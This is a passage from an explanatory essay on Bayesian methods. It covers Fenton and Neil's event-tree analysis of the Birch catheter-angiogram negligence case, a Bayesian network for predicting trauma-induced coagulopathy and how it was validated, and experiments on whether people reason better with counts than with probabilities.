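| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,311 | 5,002 | 9,950 |

Fenton and Neil add the deaths and strokes together. The catheter harms 14,952 people in a million (1.5%) and MRA harms 2,311 (0.23%), so the catheter is about six and a half times as dangerous.

### The network and the limits of trees

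Fenton and Neil had first built a Bayesian network to convince themselves that the argument was sound. In the network, death within 48 hours depends on the cause of the palsy and on whether the test correctly identifies it. With an MRA entered as the test, the probability of death is 0.231% and the probability of surviving with a stroke is zero. With the catheter, the probabilities are just over 0.5% and just under 1%. Before either test is entered, the probability of death is 0.366%, halfway between the probabilities for the two tests, as expected if each test is equally likely.

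The network therefore gives the same results as the trees. Both use the same inputs, so the match checks the arithmetic but not whether the inputs are right.

A network can hold both routes in one model, and it can relax the four conditions that Fenton and Neil give for an event tree. For a tree to work, the routes must not depend on a shared test or action that the trees leave out. There must be no more than about six variables, because each one multiplies the number of paths. Each variable must have fewer than about five outcomes, so a tree can include "large" and "small" aneurysms but not a size in millimetres. There must also be no further causes or dependencies between the variables.

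### The defence's figures

According to Fenton and Neil, the defence argued that the probability of an aneurysm could be as high as 20% and that MRA might detect only 80% of large ones. They report that the catheter remained much more dangerous even under these and other assumptions that favoured the defence, but they do not give the totals. The second row below follows from their trees if cavernous sinus pathology stays at 1% and the harmless palsy falls to 79%. The last two rows remove cavernous sinus pathology and count those patients as having the harmless palsy.

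| Assumptions | Deaths by the MRA route | Deaths by the catheter route | Strokes by the catheter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's figures | 2,311 | 5,002 | 9,950 |
| Defence's figures | 3,112 | 5,044 | 9,950 |
| Claimant's figures, no cavernous sinus pathology | 11 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Defence's figures, no cavernous sinus pathology | 812 | 44 | 10,000 |

In the first two rows, MRA leads to fewer deaths and no strokes, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much worse a death is than a stroke. MRA has fewer deaths only because of cavernous sinus pathology, which accounts for 2,300 of the 2,311 deaths by the MRA route and 5,000 of the 5,002 by the catheter route. The dispute was mainly about aneurysms, but on the claimant's figures they hardly affect the death totals.

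In the last row, the catheter saves 768 lives and causes 10,000 strokes. Adding the two outcomes together treats them as equally bad and strongly favours MRA, but the catheter is the better test if a death is more than 13 times as bad as a permanent stroke. Patients could reasonably disagree about how much worse a death is, and this can't be worked out from the trees.

The result therefore depends heavily on how common and how deadly cavernous sinus pathology is. On the defence's figures, the two tests cause equal numbers of deaths if about 0.28% of patients have it, and the catheter causes fewer if the percentage is lower. The doctors at the trial agreed that the condition was very unlikely in Birch's case but still more likely than an expanding aneurysm. If they were right, nobody can accept the defence's figure of 20% for an aneurysm and also dismiss cavernous sinus pathology, so the last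 row is an extreme case.

However, the evidence for the death rates is weaker. Cranston describes cavernous sinus pathology as less immediately threatening to life than an aneurysm, but the trees give a 50% chance that the patient dies over the weekend if cavernous sinus pathology is missed, against 2% for a missed aneurysm. Fenton and Neil say that all their probabilities came from studies supplied by the medical experts, but they do not cite a study for the 50% figure.

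The 90% detection rate matters less. *Cavernous Sinus Arteriovenous Fistula Presenting as Acute Third Nerve Palsy* describes a patient whose doctors did not recognise the abnormal vessels in the cavernous sinus on the first MRA. But even if MRA missed half of all cavernous sinus cases, it would still detect more of them than the catheter, which misses them all.

Fenton and Neil may have been too generous to the defence about the chance of an aneurysm. In court the defence's neurosurgeon suggested 15% but then accepted that this might be too high, while the claimant's experts said 1% or 2%. The defence's own neuroradiologist estimated that MRA detects 95% of aneurysms of 4 millimetres or more and fewer than half of the smallest, which is close to what the claimant's tree assumes.

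The disagreement over the base rate was partly about which group of patients Birch belonged to. Cranston notes that the patients whom the defence's neurosurgeon saw had already been through several stages of selection, so a higher proportion of them had aneurysms. Birch was in the neurosurgeons' care partly because the neurology ward had no bed, so her risk was probably lower than their experience suggested.

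### What happens after the weekend

The trees stop at 48 hours because a fuller discussion of the patient's condition could have happened on Monday. But an aneurysm that MRA missed on Saturday would still be there on Monday, and the patient might already have gone home. If 10% of missed aneurysms eventually burst instead of 2%, the last row of the table becomes about 4,060 deaths compared with 218. The catheter is then the better test if a death is more than 2.6 times as bad as a stroke.

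Estimates over a longer period are more favourable to MRA. Jacobson and Trobe (1999), in *The emerging role of magnetic resonance angiography in the management of patients*, reviewed the literature and estimated that a well-performed scan misses only 1.5% of the palsy-causing aneurysms that would burst within eight years. Even if 20% of the million patients had an aneurysm and every aneurysm would burst, MRA would miss at most 3,000, compared with 10,000 strokes caused by the catheter. They still recommended relying on MRA alone only for patients who were unlikely to have an aneurysm or likely to suffer a complication from the catheter, and Birch arguably met both conditions.

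The estimate also assumes that someone reads the scan well. *A Case of a Repeatedly Missed Aneurysm in a Patient* (Cheng, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with an 8-millimetre aneurysm that doctors missed on three scans. Her team found it three months later, when specialists re-examined the images. She survived and partly recovered, so a 48-hour tree would count the mistake as harmless.

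### Missing branches

The trees show the two tests as alternatives, but a hospital can do both. A member of the neurosurgical team told Birch's husband that if an MRA had found nothing, they would have done the catheter angiogram anyway. Nearly all of the million patients would have a clear MRA, so under that policy the MRA route would also cause about 9,800 strokes. The claimant is therefore comparing a catheter angiogram with an MRA *followed by waiting*.

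The catheter tree has the opposite fault, because it assumes that nobody looks for cavernous sinus pathology in the 48 hours after a clear angiogram. If the hospital also did a prompt MRA, deaths by the catheter route would fall from 5,002 to about 2,300, almost the same as by the MRA route. The strokes would remain, so MRA alone would still be better on the claimant's figures. Follow-up tests like these are shared actions, which Fenton and Neil exclude in their first condition for using trees.

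The trees also have no branch for deaths that the catheter causes directly. *An unruptured posterior communicating artery aneurysm ruptured during angiography* (Guo and Wu, 2019) describes a patient whose aneurysm burst during the test. One study before the court covered 19,826 catheter angiograms at the Mayo Clinic, in which 12 patients died and 27 had a permanently disabling stroke. At those rates, a million angiograms would cause about 600 deaths and 1,360 such strokes. In the last row of the table, the catheter would then save a net total of only about 160 lives and cause about eight disabling strokes for each life saved.

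The stroke rate in that study is about a seventh of the 1% used in the trees. Fenton and Neil describe 1% as the known risk for diabetic patients, but a doctor at Queen Square testified that the hospital wrote the same figure on every patient's consent form. Most of the experts eventually settled on about 1% and agreed that the evidence for a higher risk in diabetics was limited.

The comparison also leaves out false positives, which Fenton and Neil criticise medical research for ignoring. If an MRA wrongly showed an aneurysm in 1% of the patients with a harmless palsy, 9,800 of them might go on to have a catheter angiogram, and about 98 would have a stroke. These strokes would not change the ranking of the two tests, but they are nine times the number of aneurysm deaths in the claimant's MRA tree.

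### The verdict

Birch won, but not on her main argument, that the comparative risks made the choice of the catheter negligent. Under the Bolam test in English law, that choice was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their reasoning withstood logical analysis. Cranston found that other large neurosurgical units would also have gone straight to the catheter. He accepted their reasoning because missing an aneurysm could be catastrophic and the MRA available to patients at Queen Square was not of the highest quality.

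The hospital was liable because nobody had told Birch that another scan carried no risk of stroke. She testified that she would have chosen it, and the judge believed her. The parties had already agreed damages of £621,000. Fenton and Neil write that the claim rested primarily on this failure to inform and that the court accepted the claimant's case. Their account is true of the second issue at the trial, but she lost the first.

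Richard Hardie, a neurologist testifying for Birch, presented the court with "pathways" very like event trees, in which the catheter caused nearly 40 times as many strokes and deaths as MRA. Another of her experts put the ratio at 100, and Fenton and Neil's trees give 6.5. All three estimates came from Birch's side and made MRA the safer test, but the highest ratio was about fifteen times the lowest.

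The defence attacked Hardie's figures as speculative and produced at the last moment. Cranston found the pathways helpful as background, but held that they had "little bearing on the legal issue" and that the smallness of the stroke risk was irrelevant, because MRA carried no such risk. A patient can understand that difference without a Bayesian calculation, but would need one to weigh it against the chance of a missed aneurysm. *Commentary on Birch v. University College London Hospital Nhs Foundation Trust*, from the *Journal of Medical Law and Ethics*, criticises the court for not properly examining the logic of the decision to use the catheter or the meaning of "one per cent" on the consent form.

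Medical practice has since moved towards the neurologist's choice. Alhamami recommends MRA or a comparable CT scan when doctors suspect an aneurysm, and reserves the catheter for selected cases in which the first scan is inconclusive. But this is weak support for the trees, because Trobe, in *Searching for Brain Aneurysm in Third Cranial Nerve Palsy*, attributes the change in guidelines to better scans, which detect nearly all aneurysms of 4 millimetres or more when an expert reads them.

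### Did the lawyers understand it?

Fenton and Neil's best evidence about presentation comes from the claimant's own team. When the surgeon presented his formula, the barrister, the main lawyer and two other doctors said they could not understand the argument at all, and another lawyer understood part of it. After Fenton and Neil showed them the trees, everyone said they understood. The barrister described how he would explain the argument in court without mathematics.

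This is a real effect on people who had to use the argument, and it fits the experimental finding that people reason better about counts than about probabilities. But nobody tested the lawyers' understanding, for example by asking what would happen if the aneurysm rate were 20%. The lawyers also saw the trees second, had help from the people who drew them, and wanted the argument to be right. Evidence that the judge or the defence's lawyers understood the trees would be more informative, but Fenton and Neil report nothing about either.

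A single case also cannot show whether the probabilities were right. Birch's stroke is about as likely on the defence's figures as on the claimant's, since both use a 1% risk. Patients who have a catheter angiogram without complications have no reason to sue, so cases that reach court will make the test look more dangerous than it is. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* applies Bayes' theorem to five heart patients and says that so few cases cannot support calibration or validation on outside data.

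### Should courts question the calculations?

Fenton and Neil argue that courts should not try to follow the calculations of a large network by hand, because nobody can. An opponent may challenge the arrows and the probability tables, but not the Bayesian arithmetic that follows from them. They compare that arithmetic to long division on a calculator, which people trust without knowing how the circuits work. In their view, experts have set back the use of Bayes in court by explaining the calculations from first principles, which confused juries, judges and lawyers.

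Fenton and Neil are right about the arithmetic. The algorithms are standard, and two competent programs should produce the same answer from the same network. The defence also attacked Hardie mostly for his inputs and what he had left out, which are the things Fenton and Neil think people should dispute.

But an opponent who checked only the network's arrows and probability tables would miss several of the weaknesses above. The 48-hour limit is part of a variable's definition, and the decision to add strokes to deaths comes after the network has finished its calculation. Mistakes can also enter when the analysis is written up, as the misprints in the 2010 paper show. Fenton and Neil's company sells the program they used, so it is not a neutral tool that everyone owns, like a calculator. The other side would need the full model and preferably a different program to run it.

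Following the calculation also helps people find the assumptions that matter. For MRA, the network outputs a 0.231% probability of death, which doesn't show that nearly all of the risk comes from cavernous sinus pathology. In the tree, anyone can see the 1,800 and the 500 next to the 10 and the 1. A lawyer who sees them knows to ask where the 50% death rate came from, instead of arguing about whether MRA detects 95% or 80% of aneurysms. A network can provide the same information if the modeller reports how much each cause contributes to the total.

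English courts have not settled how to handle such evidence. QMLR's *Scientifically uncertain* (2026) describes several recent clinical negligence judgments in which judges had to decide what statistical results could establish about legal causation. One concerned odds ratios for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke, and another risk ratios for antibiotics given to prevent an infection in pregnancy.

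## Tests on patient data: predicting clotting failure after injury

A network's probabilities can be checked against the known outcomes of hundreds of patients, but not against a single court case. Fenton helped to build one network that has been tested this way. It predicts trauma-induced coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot normally after a serious injury. He developed it with Barbaros Yet and William Marsh, computer scientists at Queen Mary, and Zane Perkins and Nigel Tai, who work on trauma care at the Royal London Hospital. They published their method in 2014.

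### Why doctors can't wait for the laboratory

Perkins, Yet and colleagues, in *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, studied 1,091 injured patients in London, Oxford and Cologne, of whom 124 developed coagulopathy. More than half of those 124 died in hospital, mostly within a day of the injury, compared with 5.5% of the other patients.

Doctors can treat the condition with balanced transfusions of plasma, platelets and red cells, with drugs that protect clots, and with quick surgery to stop the bleeding. Early treatment works best. But these treatments can harm patients whose blood clots normally, and they use up scarce blood, so doctors cannot give them to everybody.

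Standard laboratory tests take about 45 minutes, though Thorn, Güting and colleagues (2019) describe this figure as anecdotal in *Early Identification of Acute Traumatic Coagulopathy Using Clinical Prediction Tools*. Some hospitals have faster devices that measure a clot as it forms, but these are expensive and hard to use in an emergency. Without one, the doctor has to judge from what is visible in the first few minutes.

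The laboratory result is also an imperfect measure of coagulopathy. The usual test compares the time a patient's plasma takes to clot with the normal time, and a ratio above 1.2 counts as coagulopathy. *Predicting Latent Variables with Knowledge and Data*, an early account of the method, separates the patient's true state from such measurements, as the measurement idiom does. Yet and his co-workers wanted to predict the condition itself rather than the test result that earlier scores predicted.

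To check such predictions, Perkins and colleagues had to decide which patients really had the condition. They used the laboratory test together with a program that sorted patients into normal and abnormal clusters from their clinical and laboratory records. The two methods agreed for 978 patients. Experts classified the other 113, either because the methods disagreed or because the blood sample had spoiled.

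However, according to Marsden (2020), *The Impact of a Bayesian Network for Pre-Hospital Decision-Support after Trauma*, the clustering program used lactate levels and injuries, which are also inputs to the network. The prediction and the outcome therefore share some information, which probably makes the network look slightly better than it is. The effect should be small, because the laboratory test gave the same answer for nine patients in ten.

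### Structure and probabilities

The network has five causes of coagulopathy: poor blood flow to the tissues, tissue damage, acidic blood, low body temperature, and dilution of the blood by fluids given in treatment. Doctors cannot observe most of these directly, so the network infers them from 14 inputs:

- heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and level of consciousness
- lactate, pH and base deficit (another measure of acidity), which all come from one blood gas test
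- suspected bleeding in the chest, an ultrasound scan for bleeding in the abdomen, and suspected fractures of the pelvis or long bones
- whether the injury was blunt or penetrating, and whether it involved high energy
- the volume of fluid given before the patient reached hospital

The network's arrows came from published research on how coagulopathy develops, and nearly all of its probabilities came from 600 patients treated at the Royal London between 2007 and 2011. *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, 2024) lists meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, among the sources that a Bayesian network can combine. In this network, published results supplied probabilities mainly for patients given more than two litres of fluid, because the London study had excluded these patients.

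The records contain no column for "poor blood flow", so the modellers could not fill in its table by counting patients. They used an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which works in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the probability tables.
2. Use the tables to calculate, for each patient, the probability of each hidden state.
3. Recalculate the tables as if those probabilities were recorded data.
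4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tables stop changing.

The modellers then tested the network by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting it to nine-tenths of the patients and predicting the remaining tenth, ten times over. Experts reviewed the wrong predictions, and the team changed the structure where published evidence supported it. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the cross-validation results optimistic, because the team had already seen the model's mistakes on the same patients. The results for new patients are more informative.

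### Results on new patients

Perkins and colleagues tested the finished network on 491 new patients. Of these, 373 came to the Royal London after the development period, and 118 came from Oxford and Cologne.

| Patients | Number | With coagulopathy | AUC (95% interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Royal London | 600 | 71 | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | 0.06 |
| Later patients, Royal London | 373 | 39 | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) | 0.05 |
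| Oxford and Cologne | 118 | 15 | 0.93 (0.85–1.00) | 0.06 |

(The third column adds up to 125, one more than the total that Perkins and colleagues give elsewhere.)

The network performed as well on new patients as on those it was fitted to, which is unusual for a prediction model. But three-quarters of the new patients came from the hospital where the team developed it, and only 15 patients from the other two hospitals had coagulopathy. The validation was prospective in that researchers recorded the inputs before they knew the outcomes, but no doctor used the network to treat these patients.

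A Brier score of 0.06 is also less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the average risk of 11.8% for every development patient would give a score of 0.118 × 0.882, or about 0.10. The network improves on that by 40%.

A doctor deciding whether to transfuse needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have coagulopathy. According to Thorn and colleagues, at a threshold that catches 90% of cases, the network's false positive rate was 18% in development and 8% in validation. Among 1,000 patients with a base rate of 11%, it would catch 99 of the 110 cases, but it would also flag 71 patients without coagulopathy at the lower rate and 160 at the higher one. The positive predictive value would therefore be between 38% and 58%, and doctors who transfused every flagged patient would treat many unnecessarily.

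Patients with catastrophic head injuries and no other major injury accounted for over 80% of the cases the network missed. Thorn and colleagues call these patients false positives, but they are false negatives. Researchers do not fully understand how brain injury disturbs clotting. Some false alarms came from people with minor assault injuries who had also exerted themselves violently. Hard exercise makes the blood acidic, as heavy bleeding does, but the network has no variable for exercise to account for the acidity.

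Accurate predictions do not prove that the arrows are causal, as the reversed thermometer arrow showed. These results also do not show that expert knowledge improved the predictions. Perkins and colleagues found that the network predicted better than any of its inputs alone, but they did not fit an ordinary regression to the same inputs and the same 600 patients, a comparison that would show how much the causal structure contributes.

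### Predicting with missing inputs

In an emergency, some inputs arrive late or not at all. Temperature, for example, was missing for 40% of the patients. A Bayesian network can still make a prediction, because it calculates how likely each value of a missing input is from the inputs that are available.

For example, in a simplified network with made-up numbers, 20% of injured patients have poor blood flow. Coagulopathy develops in 40% of these patients and 3% of the others. Blood pressure is low in 60% of patients with poor blood flow and 5% of the others, and lactate is high in 80% of patients with poor blood flow and 10% of the others.

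| What the doctor knows | Probability of coagulopathy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Low blood pressure | 31% |
| Low blood pressure, high lactate | 39% |
| Low blood pressure, normal lactate | 18% |

When only the low blood pressure is known, the probability of poor blood flow rises from 20% to 75%, which gives the 31% prediction. The calculation works without assuming a normal lactate, because the low blood pressure implies a 62.5% chance that the lactate is high. Averaging the last two rows, with a 62.5% weight on high lactate, also gives 31%. When the lactate result arrives, the doctor enters it and the prediction rises or falls.

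Perkins and colleagues tested the model on the 491 new patients with each input removed in turn, and the AUC did not change significantly. When they removed all three blood gas values, which are the strongest individual predictors, the AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Many of the inputs measure the same hidden causes, so the others can largely replace a missing one.

At the bedside, many inputs are missing at the same time. Wohlgemut and colleagues report a small prospective evaluation at the Royal London in which the AUC was 0.77 within seconds of arrival, 0.84 within 3 minutes, and 0.87 after 6 to 15 minutes, when the blood gas results were ready. They take these figures from a doctoral thesis by Mossadegh. Marsden cites the same thesis for an AUC of 0.98 in 61 patients, and neither they nor Marsden explain the difference. If about 11% of those 61 patients had coagulopathy, there were about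 seven cases, so the 0.98 estimate is very uncertain.

Mossadegh also measured how long staff took to collect the model's inputs in 67 trauma calls. They typically had everything except the blood gas values within 6 minutes and all 14 inputs within 15 minutes, half an hour before the usual laboratory results.

The network has a weakness in that it treats a missing measurement as uninformative, when staff may have failed to record it because the patient was desperately ill. In Marsden's data, blood pressure on arrival was missing for 31% of patients who needed ten or more units of blood, compared with 11% of those who needed four to nine. In these patients a missing blood pressure was a warning sign, and the network did not use it.

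### The dispute over a five-item score

In May 2024 a French group, Brac, Levrat and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of the tic score for early detection*, published a much simpler tool. A doctor adds up points for five findings:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Haemoglobin below 11 g/dL | 3 |
| Heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure above 0.9 | 2 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (consciousness, from 3 to 15) below 9 | 2 |
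| More than one litre of fluid before hospital | 1 |
| Norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, before hospital | 1 |

The points come from a logistic regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds for each finding. A patient with none of the five findings has log odds of −2.30, or a probability of 9%. Low haemoglobin adds 1.47 and a high ratio of heart rate to blood pressure adds 1.13, so a patient with both has log odds of 0.30, or a probability of 57%.

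Brac and colleagues derived the score from 984 patients in Lyon and tested it on 2,505 others in Grenoble and Annecy. Across all 3,489 patients, the AUC was 0.83 (0.82 in their abstract). They recommend treating a score below 2 as ruling out coagulopathy, although about 7% of patients who scored below 2 had it. Because so many patients scored below 2, these missed cases made up roughly a fifth of all coagulopathy cases.

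They considered the Bayesian network about as accurate as their score but unsuitable for early care, because doctors could not calculate it in time from its 14 variables, three of them from the laboratory. Wohlgemut and colleagues, who include several of the network's developers, replied that they had designed it for exactly this situation. They argued that the network was more accurate (AUC 0.93 against 0.83, Brier score 0.06 against 0.115) and could make predictions from incomplete information, which they said regression cannot do.

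The network does not need all 14 inputs, contrary to what Brac and colleagues assumed. The blood gas test takes only minutes, and the network predicts almost as well without it. But somebody still has to type the inputs into a computer while the team is trying to save the patient, whereas a doctor can add up the five-item score in their head.

The accuracy comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two AUCs come from different patients. The French patients were twice as likely to have coagulopathy, and Brac and colleagues defined it by the laboratory test alone. The Brier scores are even less comparable, because the base rates differ:

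| | Network, development patients | Five-item score, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with coagulopathy | 12% | 22% |
| Brier score | 0.06 | 0.115 |
| Brier score if everyone gets the average risk | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Improvement over the average | 40% | 33% |

The network is still ahead, but its lead is much smaller than it appears from the raw scores. The five-item score had an AUC of 0.80 in 2,275 older records and 0.93, the same as the network's, in 230 patients whose data the French group collected prospectively. The network's AUC in the first three minutes at the bedside was 0.77 to 0.84. The published numbers do not show that either tool is more accurate for the very early care that the two groups were arguing about.

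Regression can also cope with missing data. Brac and colleagues filled gaps in most of their records by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing value several times from the others. A program could do the same at the bedside, or a modeller could fit a separate regression for each combination of available findings, which takes only 31 formulas for five findings. A network's only advantage here is convenience, which is greater with 14 inputs.

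Wohlgemut and colleagues argue more convincingly that the five-item score loses information, because it gives the same two points to a patient just over the 0.9 threshold and to one far above it. However, using thresholds was a choice that made the score easy to add up, and a regression can use the exact measurements.

The French score may not work well elsewhere. In France a doctor attends injured patients before they reach hospital and may give norepinephrine there, so two of the five findings partly depend on that doctor's judgement. Brac and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to systems that prioritise rapid transport.

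A fair comparison would run the tools on the same patients, as Marsden did with two older scores, COAST and PACT, and a version of the network adapted for use before hospital. Among 858 patients from the Royal London, the network's AUC was 0.92, against 0.82 for COAST and 0.78 for PACT. But the network's developers had used some of those patients to develop it, and Marsden had to substitute hospital data for several inputs to the older scores. Only 293 patients had complete data for all three tools, and 13 of them had coagulopathy. In that group the AUC was 0.85 for the network, 0.74 for COAST and 0.81 for PACT, and the differences were not statistically significant.

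### Comparison with doctors

In *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (2025), Marsden, Perkins and colleagues compared the pre-hospital network with 51 expert clinicians at two air ambulance services in the south of England. The clinicians assessed 135 patients in the first half of 2019, 26 of whom developed coagulopathy. The AUC was 0.87 for the network and 0.83 for the clinicians, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The network's probabilities were better calibrated than the clinicians'.

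The network's AUC in the field was below the 0.92 it had reached on hospital records. One likely reason is that Marsden, when testing it on those records, assumed clinicians at the scene would notice every serious injury the hospital later confirmed.

The clinicians saw the network's prediction only after they had handed the patient over, because the UK medicines regulator had advised against showing it to them during treatment. They then gave their own estimate again. Marsden and colleagues write that the revised estimates "showed potential for improvement". In a thesis covering the same study, however, Marsden writes that the clinicians' performance did not improve, though they found the decisions easier.

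The network may be more useful as a second opinion. In another part of the thesis, Marsden compared it with real decisions to call for emergency blood supplies. Of 161 patients who received at least four units of blood in a day, clinicians identified 119 and the network 121. Each identified some patients the other missed, so acting on either would have caught 138, but with more false alarms. The comparison is biased towards the clinicians, because patients were more likely to receive blood if clinicians had called for it.

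All of these tests come from the group that built the network. Thorn and colleagues reviewed four prediction tools and called the network highly accurate, but concluded that none of the tools was ready for widespread use. They were not entirely independent either, since one had developed COAST and another worked at the Cologne hospital that supplied some of the network's patients.

They also advised researchers to validate existing tools instead of inventing more, but researchers keep building new ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of trauma-induced coagulopathy in early polytrauma*, built a regression model from 183 patients at one hospital, two-thirds of whom had coagulopathy. *Risk factors and preliminary prediction models for trauma-induced coagulopathy and 28-day mortality* reports an AUC of 0.825 in 128 patients. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a 2026 review,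 notes that many models for predicting bleeding have AUCs above 0.9, but most have not been externally validated.

### Better prediction and better outcomes

None of these studies shows that patients do better when doctors use the network. Perkins and colleagues say they did not assess its effect on decisions or outcomes, and the air ambulance study could not, because the prediction came too late to change treatment.

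The nearest thing to evidence is a calculation of net benefit, which counts the patients a tool correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. With *N* patients, *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives, and treatment for everyone whose risk is above a threshold *t*, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who treats patients whose risk of coagulopathy is at least 8% accepts about 11 or 12 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the net benefit formula subtracts 0.087 of a true positive for each false positive. In Marsden's 858 patients, 92 of whom had coagulopathy, treating everyone gives a net benefit of about 3 true positives per 100 patients. Using the pre-hospital network gives about 8 per 100, so it is the better policy on these assumptions. The formula assumes that treatment helps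 every patient with coagulopathy equally, and it does not measure whether anyone survives because of the prediction.

Trials of faster clotting tests show that this assumption can fail. Brac and colleagues report that more patients survived in a randomised trial when doctors used a rapid device to guide transfusion, but that a later trial, ITACTIC, did not reproduce the benefit. They suspect that ITACTIC enrolled too many low-risk patients. Predicting clotting may not reliably save lives either if measuring it directly does not.

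Marsden proposed a randomised trial in which some clinicians use the network and others do not. The results would include clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes and costs. The 2025 study was a preliminary step towards such a trial.

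## Experiments and surveys: whether people understand and use the models

An accurate prediction doesn't help a patient if the doctor misunderstands or ignores it. Fenton and Neil's evidence that people can follow a Bayesian argument presented as counts comes from the reaction of one legal team, but psychologists have tested similar claims on thousands of people.

### Counts instead of probabilities

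In the 1990s the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave versions of the Harvard question to groups of 25 Stanford students. With the original wording, 12% gave the correct answer of 2%, and 56% answered 95%. Other students read the same facts as counts: 1 out of every 1,000 Americans has the disease, and 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive. They had to say how many of the people who test positive have the disease. Of the 50 students who saw this version in two experiments, 76% were right.

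Students did best when they had to draw the problem. On a grid of 100 squares, one for each person, they circled the person with the disease and filled in everyone who tested positive. They then only had to count, and 92% were right. When other students received a grid already filled in, 76% were right, no more than when the counts were given in words. The filled-in grid is the closest of these experiments to showing a lawyer a finished event tree, and about a quarter of the Stanford students who received it got the answer wrong.

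The original question is also vaguer than the count version. For instance, it omits the share of ill people who test positive and doesn't define "false positive". Cosmides and Tooby therefore tested clearer versions that kept the percentages, but these did not produce the same improvement. They concluded that people do better when both the information and the answer are counts, because the mind evolved to keep track of events rather than handle the probability of a single case.

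Other psychologists think that counts help only because they show a smaller group inside a larger one. On this view, any format that shows the groups clearly should also help. An event tree uses counts and shows the groups, so both theories predict that it will help.

Counts also help doctors. The psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave doctors a cancer-screening problem. One of the 24 who got it stated in probabilities found the right answer, compared with 16 of the 24 who got it in counts.

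Later results are less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, tried to reconcile twenty years of experiments on natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one group of people and divide it step by step, as an event tree does. Their pooled success rates are 4% for problems stated in probabilities and 24% for problems stated in natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, still use these estimates and put the usual range with frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the task.

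#### Members of the public

The general public does worse than Stanford students. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults. In the first, 599 people in the UK considered a genetic test for diabetes. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive, as do 4,950 of the other 9,900. The correct answer is that 95 of the 5,045 people who test positive, or 1.9%, have the disease.

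Only 2 of 198 people solved the problem in natural frequencies when it used earlier researchers' wording, compared with 7 of 205 who were given probabilities. Sirota and colleagues then put each number beside the group it described and added the phrase "in addition to those 95 people" to show that the reader should add the two numbers of positive tests. After these changes, 22 of 196 people solved it. Across the seven experiments, 1% to 4% of people solved the problems with the old wording and 10% to 28% with the new.

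Counts did not help when each group had its own total. If a problem gives the number of false positives per 1,000 healthy people, the reader still has to work out how many healthy people there are. In the sixth experiment, 4% of people solved the reworded problem with such counts, compared with 23% with natural frequencies. The Stanford students could skip working out the number of healthy people, because 50 out of 1,000 healthy people is almost the same as 50 out of the 999 in the sample.

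In the first experiment, the typical error was about 1 percentage point for people who read natural frequencies in the old wording and 53 points for people who read probabilities. The difference is mostly luck, because 70 of the 82 wrong answers between 1% and 2% repeated the base rate of 1%, which happens to be close to the correct answer of 1.9%.

Pighin, Filimon and Tentori (2024), in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, found the same mistake. They tested 2,238 people in three preregistered studies, all using natural frequencies, and between 14% and 17% answered correctly. In the second study, people chose from six possible answers. Only 17.4% chose the correct one, about as many as random guessing would give, while 28% chose the base rate alone. Those who chose the base rate ignored the test result, whereas people at Harvard had mostly ignored how rare the disease was.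 A patient who reasons this way would dismiss a positive result even when it means they are several times more likely to have the disease.

The subject of the problem mattered a little. In the first study, 12% of people solved the medical problems, compared with 21.5% who solved problems with the same calculations about flying creatures on an imaginary planet. Background knowledge may distract people from the numbers they are given.

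#### Understanding and feeling informed

*Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reports an experiment in which almost 30% of people given prenatal test results as frequencies interpreted them correctly, compared with almost nobody given percentages. The two groups rated the information about equally useful, so people who misunderstand a result may not notice. For the same reason, the lawyers' own reports that they understood the event trees are weak evidence that they did.

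Teaching people to work with probabilities can help about as much as presenting the problem in frequencies. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, 577 students initially gave 68% correct answers with frequencies and 36% with probabilities. After an hour's training, 64% could solve the problem in probabilities. The training helped 173 students, while 8 did worse. In another experiment, with 342 college students, frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers.

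| People tested | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies or similar counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford students | 12% | 76% |
| Doctors | 4% | 67% |
| Pooled estimate from twenty years of experiments | 4% | 24% |
| 577 students, before training | 36% | 68% |
| UK adults, old wording | 3% | 1% |
| UK adults, new wording | not tested | 11% |

Fenton and Neil are right that counts are usually better than formulas, but a jury resembles the last two rows more than the first. If an expert presents the totals, however, jurors do not have to calculate anything. They have to judge whether the expert's assumptions are reasonable, which these experiments did not test.

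### The zero-sum fallacy

People can also misjudge evidence when no arithmetic is involved. In three experiments, Fenton and the psychologists Toby Pilditch and David Lagnado found that people tended to dismiss evidence if two rival explanations predicted it equally well. They call this the zero-sum fallacy because people seem to assume that evidence for one explanation must count against the other.

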